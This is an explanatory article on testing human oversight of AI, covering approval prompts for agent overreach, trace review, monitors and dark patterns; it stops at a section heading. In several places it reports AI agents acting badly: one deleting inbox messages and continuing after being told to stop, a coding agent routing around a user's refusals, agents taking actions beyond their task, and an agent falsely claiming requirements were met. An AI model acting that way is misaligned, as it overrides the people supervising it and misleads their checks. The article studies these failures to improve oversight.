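# Testing how human supervisors of AI systems respond to conflicting or incomplete guidance

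## What is tested, and what counts as a correct response

Human oversight of AI means that a person, the supervisor, watches an automated or AI system and approves, corrects or stops what it does. The supervisor might be a radiologist who checks an AI's reading of a scan, or a clerk who releases payments that a purchasing program has prepared. Many organisations deploy AI on the promise that a supervisor will catch its mistakes. Some laws also require human oversight, including Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which applies to systems in high-risk uses such as hiring and medicine.

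Guidance here means the written procedures, orders from superiors, alarms, displays and AI recommendations that supervisors work from. It conflicts when a supervisor cannot follow one piece without going against another, or when it contradicts the evidence. It is incomplete when it does not cover the case, or when information that a procedure relies on is missing. Testers create such cases and record what the supervisor does.

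Human oversight is worth testing because adding a supervisor does not by itself make a system safer. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* and found mixed results. In some studies operators caught the errors of automated systems, but in others they accepted wrong outputs or overrode correct ones. The EU's data protection authority, EDPS (2025), reserves the word "effective" for human involvement that has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. In their framework *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene when a risk calls for it. They also judge oversight by its results, specifically how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm.

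### Four situations

Suppose a company buys supplies using an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own. The agent finds suppliers and prepares payments, and a human reviewer approves or holds each payment. The company has told the reviewer to approve payments under $500 at once and to hold any payment to a new supplier. The agent then asks to pay $300 to a supplier the company has never used.

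The reviewer cannot follow both instructions, though each is sensible on its own. Whoever wrote them probably never considered a small payment to a stranger. The information on the screen is accurate and complete, so the difficulty comes entirely from the guidance.

In a slightly different request, the amount is still $300 and the supplier is an old one, so only the $500 rule applies and the reviewer should approve at once. But the delivery log shows that the goods never arrived, so the instruction conflicts with the evidence. The faulty guidance can also be the agent's own recommendation, for example if the agent labels a supplier "verified" but the company's register has no entry under that name.

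In a third version, the supplier database is down, so the reviewer cannot tell whether the supplier is new and so cannot tell whether the two instructions conflict. A gap in the guidance has much the same effect. For example, neither instruction covers a $700 payment to an old supplier, because the company never wrote down what to do with larger sums.

The remaining variable is time. Suppose the payment system releases any request that nobody has held within 60 seconds, while a phone call to check the supplier takes ten minutes. The contradiction in the guidance is the same as before, but a careful reviewer no longer has time to resolve it by checking or asking. It therefore makes sense to test the same request twice, once with a one-minute deadline and once with an hour, because a tester who changes both the request and the deadline cannot tell which caused a mistake.

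### Fixing the correct response in advance

There are at least four ways to decide, before the test begins, what the reviewer should do with the $300 request, and they do not all lead to the same answer.

The company can adopt a precedence rule, which states in advance which of two conflicting instructions to follow. If a hold takes precedence over an approval, the reviewer who holds the payment is right and the one who approves it is wrong. If the company ranks the $500 rule higher, the same responses get the opposite scores.

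The correct response is different if the reviewer is expected to escalate, which means passing a decision to someone with more authority or knowledge. Here, that might mean contacting the finance manager within ten minutes. A reviewer who holds the payment and tells nobody has then failed, even though the money is safe. Gaube and colleagues make escalation a regular part of their framework, in which a supervisor who meets a risk they cannot handle themselves flags it to another layer of oversight, such as the developers. A tester who uses this standard also has to decide what counts as correct when the finance manager does not answer.

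A safe default is the action that does the least damage if the supervisor turns out to be wrong. For most payments that means holding, since the company can pay a day late but may never recover money from a fraud. The choice must be justified for each task, though, because if the $300 buys a part for a failing cold store, holding the payment lets the stock spoil.

Where no rule exists, the tester can ask experts. For example, ten experienced purchasing managers might each judge the request alone before the test, and the tester would adopt an answer that at least eight of them give. This is probably the weakest of the four standards. Experts who read a case at leisure may expect too much of a reviewer with 60 seconds, so they need the same screen and time limit. And if the tester drops every request on which fewer than eight experts agree, only the easy cases remain, although the test was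 meant to examine hard ones.

Without such a standard, the test cannot be scored. Suppose six reviewers approve the $300 payment and four hold it. The tester can report the split, which may show the company that its instructions are unclear, but cannot call either group mistaken, because each followed one instruction and broke the other. Choosing the standard afterwards is worse, because the outcome will influence the choice. Approval will look careless if the supplier turns out to be a fraud. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, raise this problem for audits of oversight. They argue that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and its owner could defend it in hindsight as the best one possible. They add that some goals have no agreed truth to test against. Fairness, for example,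 has several definitions, and no system can satisfy all of them at once.

Even when every case has a known correct answer, researchers still have to decide what score counts as a pass. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) shows how much depends on that decision. In the study, 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. More than a third were final-year medical students, and the rest were practising physicians. The researchers knew the right answer for each recording and made the AI less accurate over four blocks of ten, from 90% correct in the first to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. Participants classified 81% of the recordings correctly in the first block and 58% in the last.

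Schlicker and colleagues offer two possible criteria for judging whether this was successful oversight, and the two give opposite verdicts on three of the four blocks. One requires person and AI together to beat the AI alone. By that criterion, participants failed in the first block and passed in the other three. The other requires them to do no worse than people working unaided, and by that criterion they failed in those same three blocks. The unaided figure comes from the half of participants who gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. A company should pick its criterion before it sees the data, and base the choice on what it wants the supervisor for.

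### Where a supervisor can fail

Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a loop in which the supervisor monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides, intervenes, and then monitors again. A somewhat finer division is useful for conflicting or incomplete guidance, because a reviewer can make a mistake at six or more points in handling the $300 request. The table assumes that the company has ranked the new-supplier rule higher and also wants to be told about each conflict.

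| Step | How the reviewer fails | What the tester needs to record |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Reads "$300" and never looks at the supplier's name | Which parts of the screen the reviewer opened |
| Diagnosing | Takes the unfamiliar name for an old supplier that has rebranded | The reviewer's own account of the case |
| Choosing the rule | Knows that the supplier is new and applies the $500 rule anyway | The instruction that the reviewer cites as the reason |
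| Acting | Decides to hold the payment and presses the wrong button | The command that reached the payment system |
| Escalating | Holds the payment and does not inform the finance manager | Messages and their recipients |
| Acting in time | Presses "hold" after 70 seconds, when the money has gone | The time of each action |

In every row except the one on escalation, the company has paid a new supplier without a check. If a test records only the payment, the company cannot work out whether to redesign the screen, retrain the reviewer or rewrite the instructions.

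People can correct an AI's individual errors without noticing the malfunction behind them. In the heart-sound experiment, participants must have rejected some of the AI's wrong answers, because they outscored it. Yet only 12.5% of them reported afterwards, without a prompt, that they had noticed the AI getting worse, and only 37.5% did so when the researchers asked about changes in the system.

Some failures are due more to the set-up than to the person. For example, a reviewer whose screen omits the supplier's history will fail to notice a problem that only the history reveals, and training won't help. Gaube and colleagues name three preconditions for monitoring: the relevant information must be available, the supervisor must be able to detect it, and the supervisor must interpret it correctly. They add two for intervention, capability and feasibility. Capability includes authority, skill,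 willingness, a correct picture of the situation and coordination with colleagues. Feasibility means that an intervention exists, fits the case, and takes no more time and effort than the situation allows.

The framework draws on four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out earlier. A supervisor needs causal power (such as a hold button that works), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation and the remedies), self-control, and fitting intentions. The self-control condition rules out jobs too dull for a normal person to stay focused on. According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for what happens, so an effective supervisor is a morally responsible one who also wants to prevent the harm. They present this as one workable account among several possible ones.

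Testers can check fairly easily whether a button works, but it is harder to check what a reviewer intends or whether they are paying attention. If the payment system holds every request that gets no answer, a reviewer who has fallen asleep will have a perfect record of holds on new suppliers. The log therefore has to show whether each hold came from a decision or a timeout.

One cause of failure is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little regard for contrary evidence. Sterz and colleagues quote an older description, in which people use the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The reviewer who sees the agent's "verified" label and does not open the register is an example. A single wrong approval does not prove automation bias, because the reviewer might have made the same mistake without the label. To show it,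 a tester has to present comparable requests with and without the agent's recommendation, and find more wrong approvals when the recommendation is wrong than when there is none.

A reviewer can follow the procedure and get a bad outcome, or break it and get a good one. Suppose that a hold takes precedence over an approval. A reviewer who holds the $300 responds correctly, even if the supplier is honest and cancels an order that the company badly needed. A reviewer who approves the payment without looking makes an error, even if the goods arrive the next day. If the tester scores each case by its outcome, luck affects the score, and reviewers learn that skipping the check is worthwhile. Outcomes still determine whether the procedure itself is any good, which is why EDPS and the Dagstuhl framework define effectiveness by them. The tester therefore needs to record outcomes separately from whether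 reviewers followed the procedure. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025), the Dagstuhl seminar report, also lists separate measures: whether supervisors detect and override wrong outputs, whether they keep to the oversight protocol, and how performance develops over the long term.

### Scoring

Suppose a tester has fixed the correct response to 200 requests. The reviewer should stop the 100 faulty ones and approve the 100 sound ones. Two numbers describe the reviewer's performance. The hit rate H is the share of faulty requests that the reviewer stops, and the rest are misses. The false-stop rate F is the share of sound requests that the reviewer stops. Psychologists usually call a false stop a false alarm.

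A hit rate is of little use without a false-stop rate. A reviewer who stops every request without reading any has a hit rate of 100%, but also a false-stop rate of 100%, and the company can't make any purchases.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, separates a reviewer's skill from their caution. It assumes that every request arouses some suspicion, and that faulty requests arouse more on average than sound ones. Suspicion varies within each group, so the groups overlap, and an honest supplier can look more suspicious than a fraudulent one. The reviewer stops a request when suspicion passes a threshold, called the criterion. If we draw each group's suspicion scores as a bell curve, skill is the distance between the two peaks and caution is the position of the criterion.

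The formulas need a function z, which turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below its middle, so z(50%) = 0. About 84% of it lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1. Then:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The sensitivity d' ("d-prime") is the distance between the peaks. When d' is zero, the reviewer cannot tell faulty requests from sound ones. The value c is the criterion's position relative to the neutral point midway between the peaks. The reviewer leans towards letting requests through when c is positive and towards stopping them when it is negative.

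For a reviewer with H = 80% and F = 10%, z(80%) is about 0.84 and z(10%) is about −1.28, so d' = 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 and c = −(0.84 − 1.28)/2 = 0.22. This reviewer distinguishes the two kinds of request well and is slightly inclined to approve. The table compares this reviewer with three others, all invented.

| Reviewer | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly inclined to approve | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
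| Equally skilled, more suspicious | 95% | 32% | 2.11 | −0.59 |
| Stops nearly everything | 95% | 90% | 0.36 | −1.46 |
| Stops everything | 100% | 100% | 0 | −2.58 |

Judged by hit rate, the reviewer who stops nearly everything equals the more suspicious one and beats the first by 15 points. Judged by d', that reviewer can hardly tell a faulty request from a sound one. (The last row needs a small correction, because z has no finite value at 100%. A common remedy adds half a case to each count, here to the stops and to the approvals in each group.)

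The two weaknesses call for different remedies. A reviewer with low d' needs better information or more training, while one whose c is in the wrong place needs different instructions or incentives. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives examples from other trades. Quality inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, usually because their criterion changes while their ability to see faults stays the same. Radiologists who disagreed about the same X-rays differed partly in how readily they reported a finding. They were later told to go through all images with a low threshold, then re-examine the positive ones with a high threshold.

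Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to the supervision of AI. They treat reliable error detection as crucial to effective oversight, and ask whether each feature of the task, the system or the person changes the supervisor's sensitivity to errors or readiness to report them. Automation bias could affect either. A reviewer who stops opening the register because the agent seems reliable has lost sensitivity, while one who sees the discrepancy but wants more proof before contradicting the agent has become less ready to report it. Langer and colleagues also extend the scheme from inaccurate outputs to unfair ones, which requires choosing a standard of fairness first so that cases can be sorted into faulty and sound. They offer a way to frame experiments, but data from actual supervisors are needed to show which factors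 matter most.

Stanislaw and Todorov note that d' is independent of the criterion only if both groups of scores form bell curves of equal width. Testers cannot check this from stop-or-approve decisions alone, but they can if they ask for a graded judgment, such as suspicion on a scale from one to six. Graded judgments also let them calculate a measure of sensitivity that relies less on this assumption. Testers must decide beforehand whether an escalation, such as passing the $300 request to the finance manager, counts as a stop or gets its own score. Where a fraud costs far more than a delay, the company should want a negative c rather than a neutral one. Half of the requests in this example are faulty, a far higher share than in most real work, and this affects how supervisors score.

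### Five formats

Testers can present the same request in several ways. A questionnaire describes the case in writing and asks the supervisor what they would do. In a scripted simulation, the supervisor works through prepared cases on a screen, as the participants did with the heart sounds. A full simulator reproduces the whole workplace, including its instruments, colleagues and time pressure. An injected fault is an error, missing signal or contradiction that testers add to real work, knowing what the correct response is. In a covert test, supervisors do not know at the time that they are being tested. An injected fault can be covert or announced.

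The format of a test limits which steps it can measure. A questionnaire about the $300 payment would show the company which of its two instructions the reviewers rank higher, but not whether they would have spotted the new supplier on a busy afternoon, because the question points it out.

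## People approving the actions of AI agents that exceed their task

An AI agent overreaches when it acts beyond the task its user set, for example when someone asks it to book a ride to the airport and it also buys travel insurance. A common safeguard is the approval prompt, in which the agent describes what it is about to do and waits for a person to allow or deny it. The user's instructions often don't mention the extra action, so whoever answers the prompt has incomplete guidance.

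In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested how well people use these prompts. Yan preregistered the experiment, filing the planned analysis before collecting the data, and ran it in August 2026 through UserTesting, an online study platform. Participants had to live in the United States and work outside the software industry, and 113 remained after exclusions.

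Participants supervised a simulated assistant through one day of sorting email, getting to the airport and finishing the trip plans. Everyone saw the same 18 actions, each with a plain description of the data, recipient or amount involved. The day's goals required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride. The other seven exceeded the task, and nothing on the screen indicated which ones they were.

Yan compared three ways of giving permission. In the approve-everything group, 34 people decided whether to allow each of the 18 actions. In the screening group, a language model had already allowed eight actions, and 44 people decided on the other ten, which included all seven overreach actions. In the standing-rules group, 35 people first set a rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information. The rule could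 be "allow", "never" or "ask", which meant that the person would decide when the agent reached such an action. Five required actions, such as looking up the travel time, fell outside the four kinds and ran automatically.

Like a precedence rule, a standing rule can settle a question before anyone faces a plausible request. Software can also enforce standing rules, whereas an instruction to the agent may have no effect. Yan cites a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, then watched it delete messages from her inbox and continue after she told it to stop.

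### Rules that postpone the decision

The standing-rules group blocked the least overreach, about 40% (97 of 245 actions), compared with 53.9% in the screening group and 59.6% in the approve-everything group. After statistical adjustment, the standing-rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the approve-everything group (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The adjusted gap with the screening group was 14.5 points, but it is not statistically reliable after Yan corrects for multiple comparisons. Most of the required actions went ahead in all three groups.

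The rules that people chose explain much of this. Of the 140 standing rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four kinds of action. An "ask" rule resembles an escalation, except that the same person makes the decision later, while the agent waits.

When prompted, participants mostly said yes. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in the standing-rules group, participants approved 133 and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. The table gives the share of prompts that participants approved for each overreach action.

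| Overreach action | Approve everything | Model screens first | Standing rule was "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 of 34 (88%) | 37 of 44 (84%) | 31 of 31 (100%) |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 (35%) | 22 of 44 (50%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 of 34 (35%) | 16 of 44 (36%) | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 (35%) | 18 of 44 (41%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
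| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 of 34 (21%) | 13 of 44 (30%) | 15 of 31 (48%) |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 11 of 34 (32%) | 17 of 44 (39%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| Read private messages | 12 of 34 (35%) | 19 of 44 (43%) | 17 of 23 (74%) |
| All prompts for overreach | 96 of 238 (40%) | 142 of 308 (46%) | 133 of 199 (67%) |

The last column leaves out anyone who had chosen "never" for that kind of action, and these may well have been the strictest people. A fairer comparison counts every overreach action that went ahead, with or without a prompt. By that measure, 60% went ahead under standing rules and 40% in the approve-everything group, so leaving those people out does not explain the gap.

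Broad categories are part of the problem. A "never" rule on spending would have blocked the lounge pass but also the ride to the airport, which the user had asked for. But breadth can't be the whole explanation, because 23 of 35 participants chose "ask" for private data, where both actions in the simulated day were overreach and a "never" rule would have blocked nothing the user had asked for. Participants could not know this when they set the rule, and Yan thinks keeping the choice open may have seemed reasonable.

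It is less clear why people approved more once they had set rules. They may have felt that the rules already protected them, but the experiment did not test this. The groups also differed in several ways, including the number of prompts and when participants made their decisions. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so a company that surveyed its supervisors would not have learned which design let through the most actions that exceeded the task. The rules did not clearly save time either. They cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but participants who set rules spent 129 seconds on permissions, including the time to set the rules, compared with 142 seconds in the approve-everything group. That difference could easily be due to chance.

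The study has several weaknesses. Yan is its only author, sessions lasted about 11 minutes, and participants had nothing at stake because the money, messages and trip were fictional. Assignment to groups was not fully random. After the first 100 submissions, Yan extended recruitment and put every new participant in the standing-rules group to bring its size closer to that of the other groups. Among the 94 valid participants from the original random assignment, the gap between standing rules and approving everything was 25.0 points, so the late recruits did not create it, but only 16 of those 94 people had set rules. The study had no formal ethics review because Yan had no access to a review board, though participants gave informed consent and the simulation touched no real accounts.

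### Fault or gap in the instructions

The signal detection formulas from the previous section give a rough picture of the approve-everything group. Its hit rate H is 59.6%. Participants let 94.1% of the required actions through, so the false-stop rate F is 5.9%. With z(59.6%) at about 0.24 and z(5.9%) at about −1.56:

d' = 0.24 + 1.56 = 1.80

c = −(0.24 − 1.56) / 2 = 0.66

These supervisors could tell overreach from required actions fairly well, but they clearly leaned towards approving. The figures are only illustrative because they pool 34 people who may have differed greatly. Averaging a few people who denied almost everything with many who approved almost everything could produce the same H and F as a group of similar people.

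Participants in the screening group stopped about 11% of the sound requests they saw, although 96.9% of all required actions went ahead. Eight of the 11 required actions ran without any human decision, and the model never blocked anything by itself. The missing 3.1%, about 15 actions, must therefore have been denials of the three required actions that participants did see, which made up 132 requests. Counting every required action would give a false-stop rate of only about 3%, so a tester has to calculate F from the cases that reached the supervisor, not from everything the agent did. The higher rate does not make these participants worse judges than the other group, since the model had removed the easy requests.

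Both calculations accept Yan's labels, but the label that counts calling the airport to confirm the flight as overreach looks doubtful. In the approve-everything group, 88% of participants approved the call, while no other overreach action got more than 35%. Excluding the call lowers the group's approvals of overreach from 96 of 238 (40%) to 66 of 204 (32%) and raises d' to about 2.0. It also lowers the rate from 46% to 40% in the screening group and from 67% to 61% for the "ask" prompts. The order of the groups stays the same, so the main finding does not depend on the call, but the estimate of how often people miss overreach is lower without it.

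Yan counted an action as overreach if the day's stated goals did not require it, and the call fits that definition. But the instructions did not forbid the call or tell participants to refuse actions outside the task, and a traveller might well be glad that somebody had checked. Participants had also read that they should supervise the agent like a new assistant and that there were no right or wrong answers. The call is probably better described as falling in a gap in the instructions, which the person taking the trip had every right to fill. There is a stronger case for calling the public post a fault, because other people see it and the user may not be able to take it back. The $12 insurance falls between the two.

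Yan recognises this problem and treats what the task authorised and what the person wanted as separate standards. Before the simulated day, participants said how they would want an assistant to handle eight example actions. In the standing-rules group, 56 of the later prompts for overreach concerned something that the participant had earlier answered with "never", and participants approved 24 of them. These approvals are more likely to be real errors than the airport call, although some people may have changed their minds when they saw the actual request.

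A reviewer who approves payments for a company has less freedom than Yan's participants. The company decides what the agent may do, so the reviewer has to stop an unauthorised purchase even if they like it. Hit rates from people who supervise their own assistant may therefore be a poor guide to how employees would perform. Employees might be stricter because they can't change the rules, or more careless because they aren't spending their own money.

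### Evidence from earlier steps

In Yan's experiment, the description of each action contained the information the supervisor needed. In longer tasks, the error often occurs several steps earlier, and the supervisor has to look for it in the trace, the record of what the agent did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies on how people check these traces. The studies used Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising an agent that browses the web and runs code. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and eight people took part in both of the first two.

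In the opening study, participants ran three tasks side by side. One was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants working with the agent got this wrong in 10 of 12 completed attempts. In six cases the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Half of the participants in those cases noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. The task description did not say where the family lived, which affects the price. The agent assumed, without asking, that they lived outside Washington State, and only two participants noticed. Participants did better on simpler tasks, failing in one of nine attempts to put a pizza in an online cart.

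The researchers then showed people finished runs and asked whether the agent's answer was correct. They replaced the long trace with one of three kinds of summary. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a text with citations linked each claim to a screenshot, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants identified 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. However, they took almost nine minutes per task with the specification, compared with six and a half with the other two. The comparison is loose because each kind of summary came with different tasks.

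People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart probably encourages this, because it shows that the agent visited the right website but not that it misread the page. Participants failed at the noticing step described in the previous section, and the neat outline gave them little reason to look further.

For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the full trace and compared it with the ordinary trace display. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with each display, two correct and two wrong. Accuracy was 73% with the ordinary display and 77% with the new one. Their published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with both displays. The gain came entirely from correct answers, of which participants rejected two with the ordinary display and none with the new one.

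Participants who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the new display, reporting an average confidence of 4.8 on a scale from one to seven, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary display. Participants also found errors faster with the new display, in 230 seconds instead of 271, though with so few people the interval for that difference includes zero. The researchers had prepared the annotations by hand to follow the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the screen showed a green check mark next to it. This guidance contradicted the evidence and appeared where people looked first.

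*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) examines requests that look harmless unless the supervisor knows what came before. In its example, a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, but sending the file would violate the user's instruction to share only totals.

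The study recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four approval screens. Each participant judged six sound requests and six faulty ones, for a total of 960 decisions. The faulty requests included both the invoice kind and simpler cases in which the request itself showed the problem. The screens ranged from a short description of the next action to a display that arranged all the evidence around the action's consequence, for instance by stating that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. Every fact on that last screen was also in the full chronological log. The published counts are enough to calculate d' and c for each screen, again pooled across people.

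| What the screen showed | Faulty requests approved | Sound requests approved | d' | c | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | 0.75 | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 | 23 s |
| Also the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | 0.19 | 33 s |

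Further down the table, participants became better at distinguishing the two kinds of request, but also less inclined to approve either. Some of the improvement in the hit rate therefore came from extra caution, which also led them to approve fewer sound requests. They took about twice as long with the fullest screens as with the short description, which would be a serious burden for someone with hundreds of requests to review.

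Most of the improvement came from showing people the evidence, and the effect of rearranging it is less certain. After adjustment, the consequence screen, which rearranges the evidence, reduced approvals of faulty requests by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister the analysis and call it exploratory. When the fault depended on a chain of several earlier steps, participants approved 7 of 30 requests with either display.

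The statements about consequences in this experiment were always true. In practice, software would have to produce them, and when the researchers tested their own monitor on 120 faulty cases, it missed seven and gave no clear result on six more. They say the next study needs to give people wrong or incomplete summaries and measure whether they notice. The confidence ratings from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues are a reason to expect that people will have trouble noticing.

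Hossain and colleagues also let the monitor block requests without a human reviewer. They tested it with two small language models as agents, using 120 runs per agent in each condition. The monitor reduced the number of runs in which a forbidden action went through from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other, but each agent completed four fewer sound tasks. These results are probably too favorable, because the attacks were scripted and the monitor had a full record of events. A company deciding what to ask of its reviewers should first find out which faults software can stop without them.

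### When the website manipulates the agent

Guidance can also come from a third party who wants the agent to overreach. Many websites use dark patterns, designs that steer visitors towards choices they would not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing their data. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 imitation websites with one dark pattern each and recruited 22 people through social media and word of mouth. Each person did eight tasks alone and, for the other eight, watched a recording of Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent. They could pause the recording, let it continue to show approval, or skip the task if they disagreed with what the agent did.

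In most tasks, supervised runs avoided the manipulation more often than people did alone. Avoidance rose from 33% to 80% with the pre-ticked box and from 45% to 82% with a confusingly worded consent question. According to the study's text, people did better as supervisors in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its table shows improvement in 10, no change in four and a decline in two. One decline was on a site that misled visitors into thinking they had to register, where avoidance fell from 40% to 25%. Each percentage is based on only about 11 people.

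It is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to the supervisors. When Tang and colleagues tested Operator without a supervisor in an earlier phase of the study, it avoided the manipulation in 11 tasks and stopped to ask for confirmation in the other five. The agent's own behavior may therefore explain most of the improvement in those 11 tasks. Human decisions mattered most in the other five, where supervised runs had their lowest scores, ranging from 82% down to 25%.

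These rates are also an uncertain measure of skill. All 16 websites contained a manipulation, so the study could not measure how often participants stop a task when there is no manipulation. Participants often ended a task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions, and so avoided manipulations they had not identified.

Participants were slightly less aware of the manipulation as supervisors, reporting that they noticed none in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. Several had looked only at the product or browser tab that the agent chose. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." A supervisor can approve a choice without seeing the alternatives, which a person shopping alone has to look at in order to choose. Eight participants also described switching between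 the agent's written plan and its actions on the page, and some missed actions while doing so.

### Repeated approval at work

None of these experiments lasted long enough to show how people respond after a thousand prompts. Approval fatigue occurs when people become less careful as they answer many similar requests. Most of the evidence for it in AI supervision comes from software developers, who use coding agents daily. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions.

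Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and about a fifth said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. The true share is probably higher, since people tend to flatter themselves in such answers. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests began to look alike. Another objected that having to click every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster".

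The decline varies by request. About three quarters of respondents check a request more closely if the agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and almost two thirds do so if the request is unexpected. Skimming the rest may be a sensible use of limited attention, provided that dangerous requests look dangerous, but the invoice file in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues did not look dangerous.

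Time pressure makes oversight worse. A developer with three hours to deliver described reading nothing, testing the result and shipping it if it worked. Another problem arose when one interviewee refused several requests from a coding agent. The agent stopped asking and continued by another route, and the interviewee could not tell whether that route respected the refusals. Others found that an agent stayed within its permissions but still did more than they had asked, for example by changing other projects in a shared workspace.

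Prompts are only one part of how developers supervise agents. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. They found four kinds of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result. They conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and that some treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69% said they step in while the agent works and 52% said they check the result afterwards. 40% also said they let the agent run with little active monitoring at least some of the time.

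If fatigue is common, how software uses past approvals matters. Yan suggests that an agent could look for patterns in a user's decisions and propose a narrower rule, such as always allowing messages to one particular recipient. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect habit or hurry, so a system that learns from it could permanently allow actions the user approved carelessly. Under Yan's proposal, the user must confirm each new rule, but a tired user may approve that prompt like the others.

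All this evidence comes from volunteers describing their own behaviour, but a figure from actual use is also hard to interpret. Salerno and colleagues cite a report that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its permission prompts. Whether that amounts to rubber-stamping depends on how many of the requests were sound. Yan's approve-everything group approved 94.1% of required actions and 40.3% of overreach. If only one request in 50 were overreach, people who behaved like that group would approve 93% of all requests, even without fatigue. An approval log that does not record which requests were faulty would show neither the absence of fatigue nor the approval of two in five overreaching requests.

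## Nurses given misleading predictions by a medical AI

Old hospital records show which patients went on to need emergency care, so testers who use them know which of an AI's predictions are wrong. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) used such records in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, a study in *npj Digital Medicine*. They asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to judge which patients were heading for an emergency, with help from an AI that was right about some patients and badly wrong about others.

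Participants took the role of a nurse monitoring patients remotely. The screen showed each patient's demographic details, vital signs and laboratory results, according to *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Ohio State University's news release on the study. A misleading prediction therefore conflicted with evidence on the same screen.

### Joint Activity Testing

The researchers have been developing their method, Joint Activity Testing, since 2020. It measures how well a person and a machine do a task together as the task gets harder.

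The tester begins by choosing cases of varying difficulty, which in this study meant varying quality of the AI's predictions. The cases came from real intensive care patients, and the algorithm's predictions for them ranged from good to very bad.

People then work through the cases with and without the AI. Each participant reviewed ten patients and rated their concern for each from 0 to 10. The correct response was high concern for patients who had an emergency and low concern for the rest. There were four set-ups: no AI, a percentage for how likely the patient was to need emergency care (shown as a solid red bar), annotations highlighting relevant data in the patient's vital signs, and both the percentage and the annotations.

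Finally, the tester plots the results on a Joint Performance Graph, which in this study shows how well people did with the AI against how good its prediction was. A flat line would mean people do equally well whether the AI is right or wrong. A steep line means their performance depends on the AI's, and wherever the line drops below the level of people working unaided, the AI is doing harm. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, a page that lists commercial uses for the method, uses the term "brittleness" for a collapse of performance in critical situations.

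Morey and Rayo write in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* that the method should also help testers anticipate situations they did not test, which is more ambitious than describing the cases on the graph. A line through a few patients can suggest that worse predictions will do more harm, but it cannot reveal a kind of error that didn't occur in any of their cases.

### The size of the gains and losses

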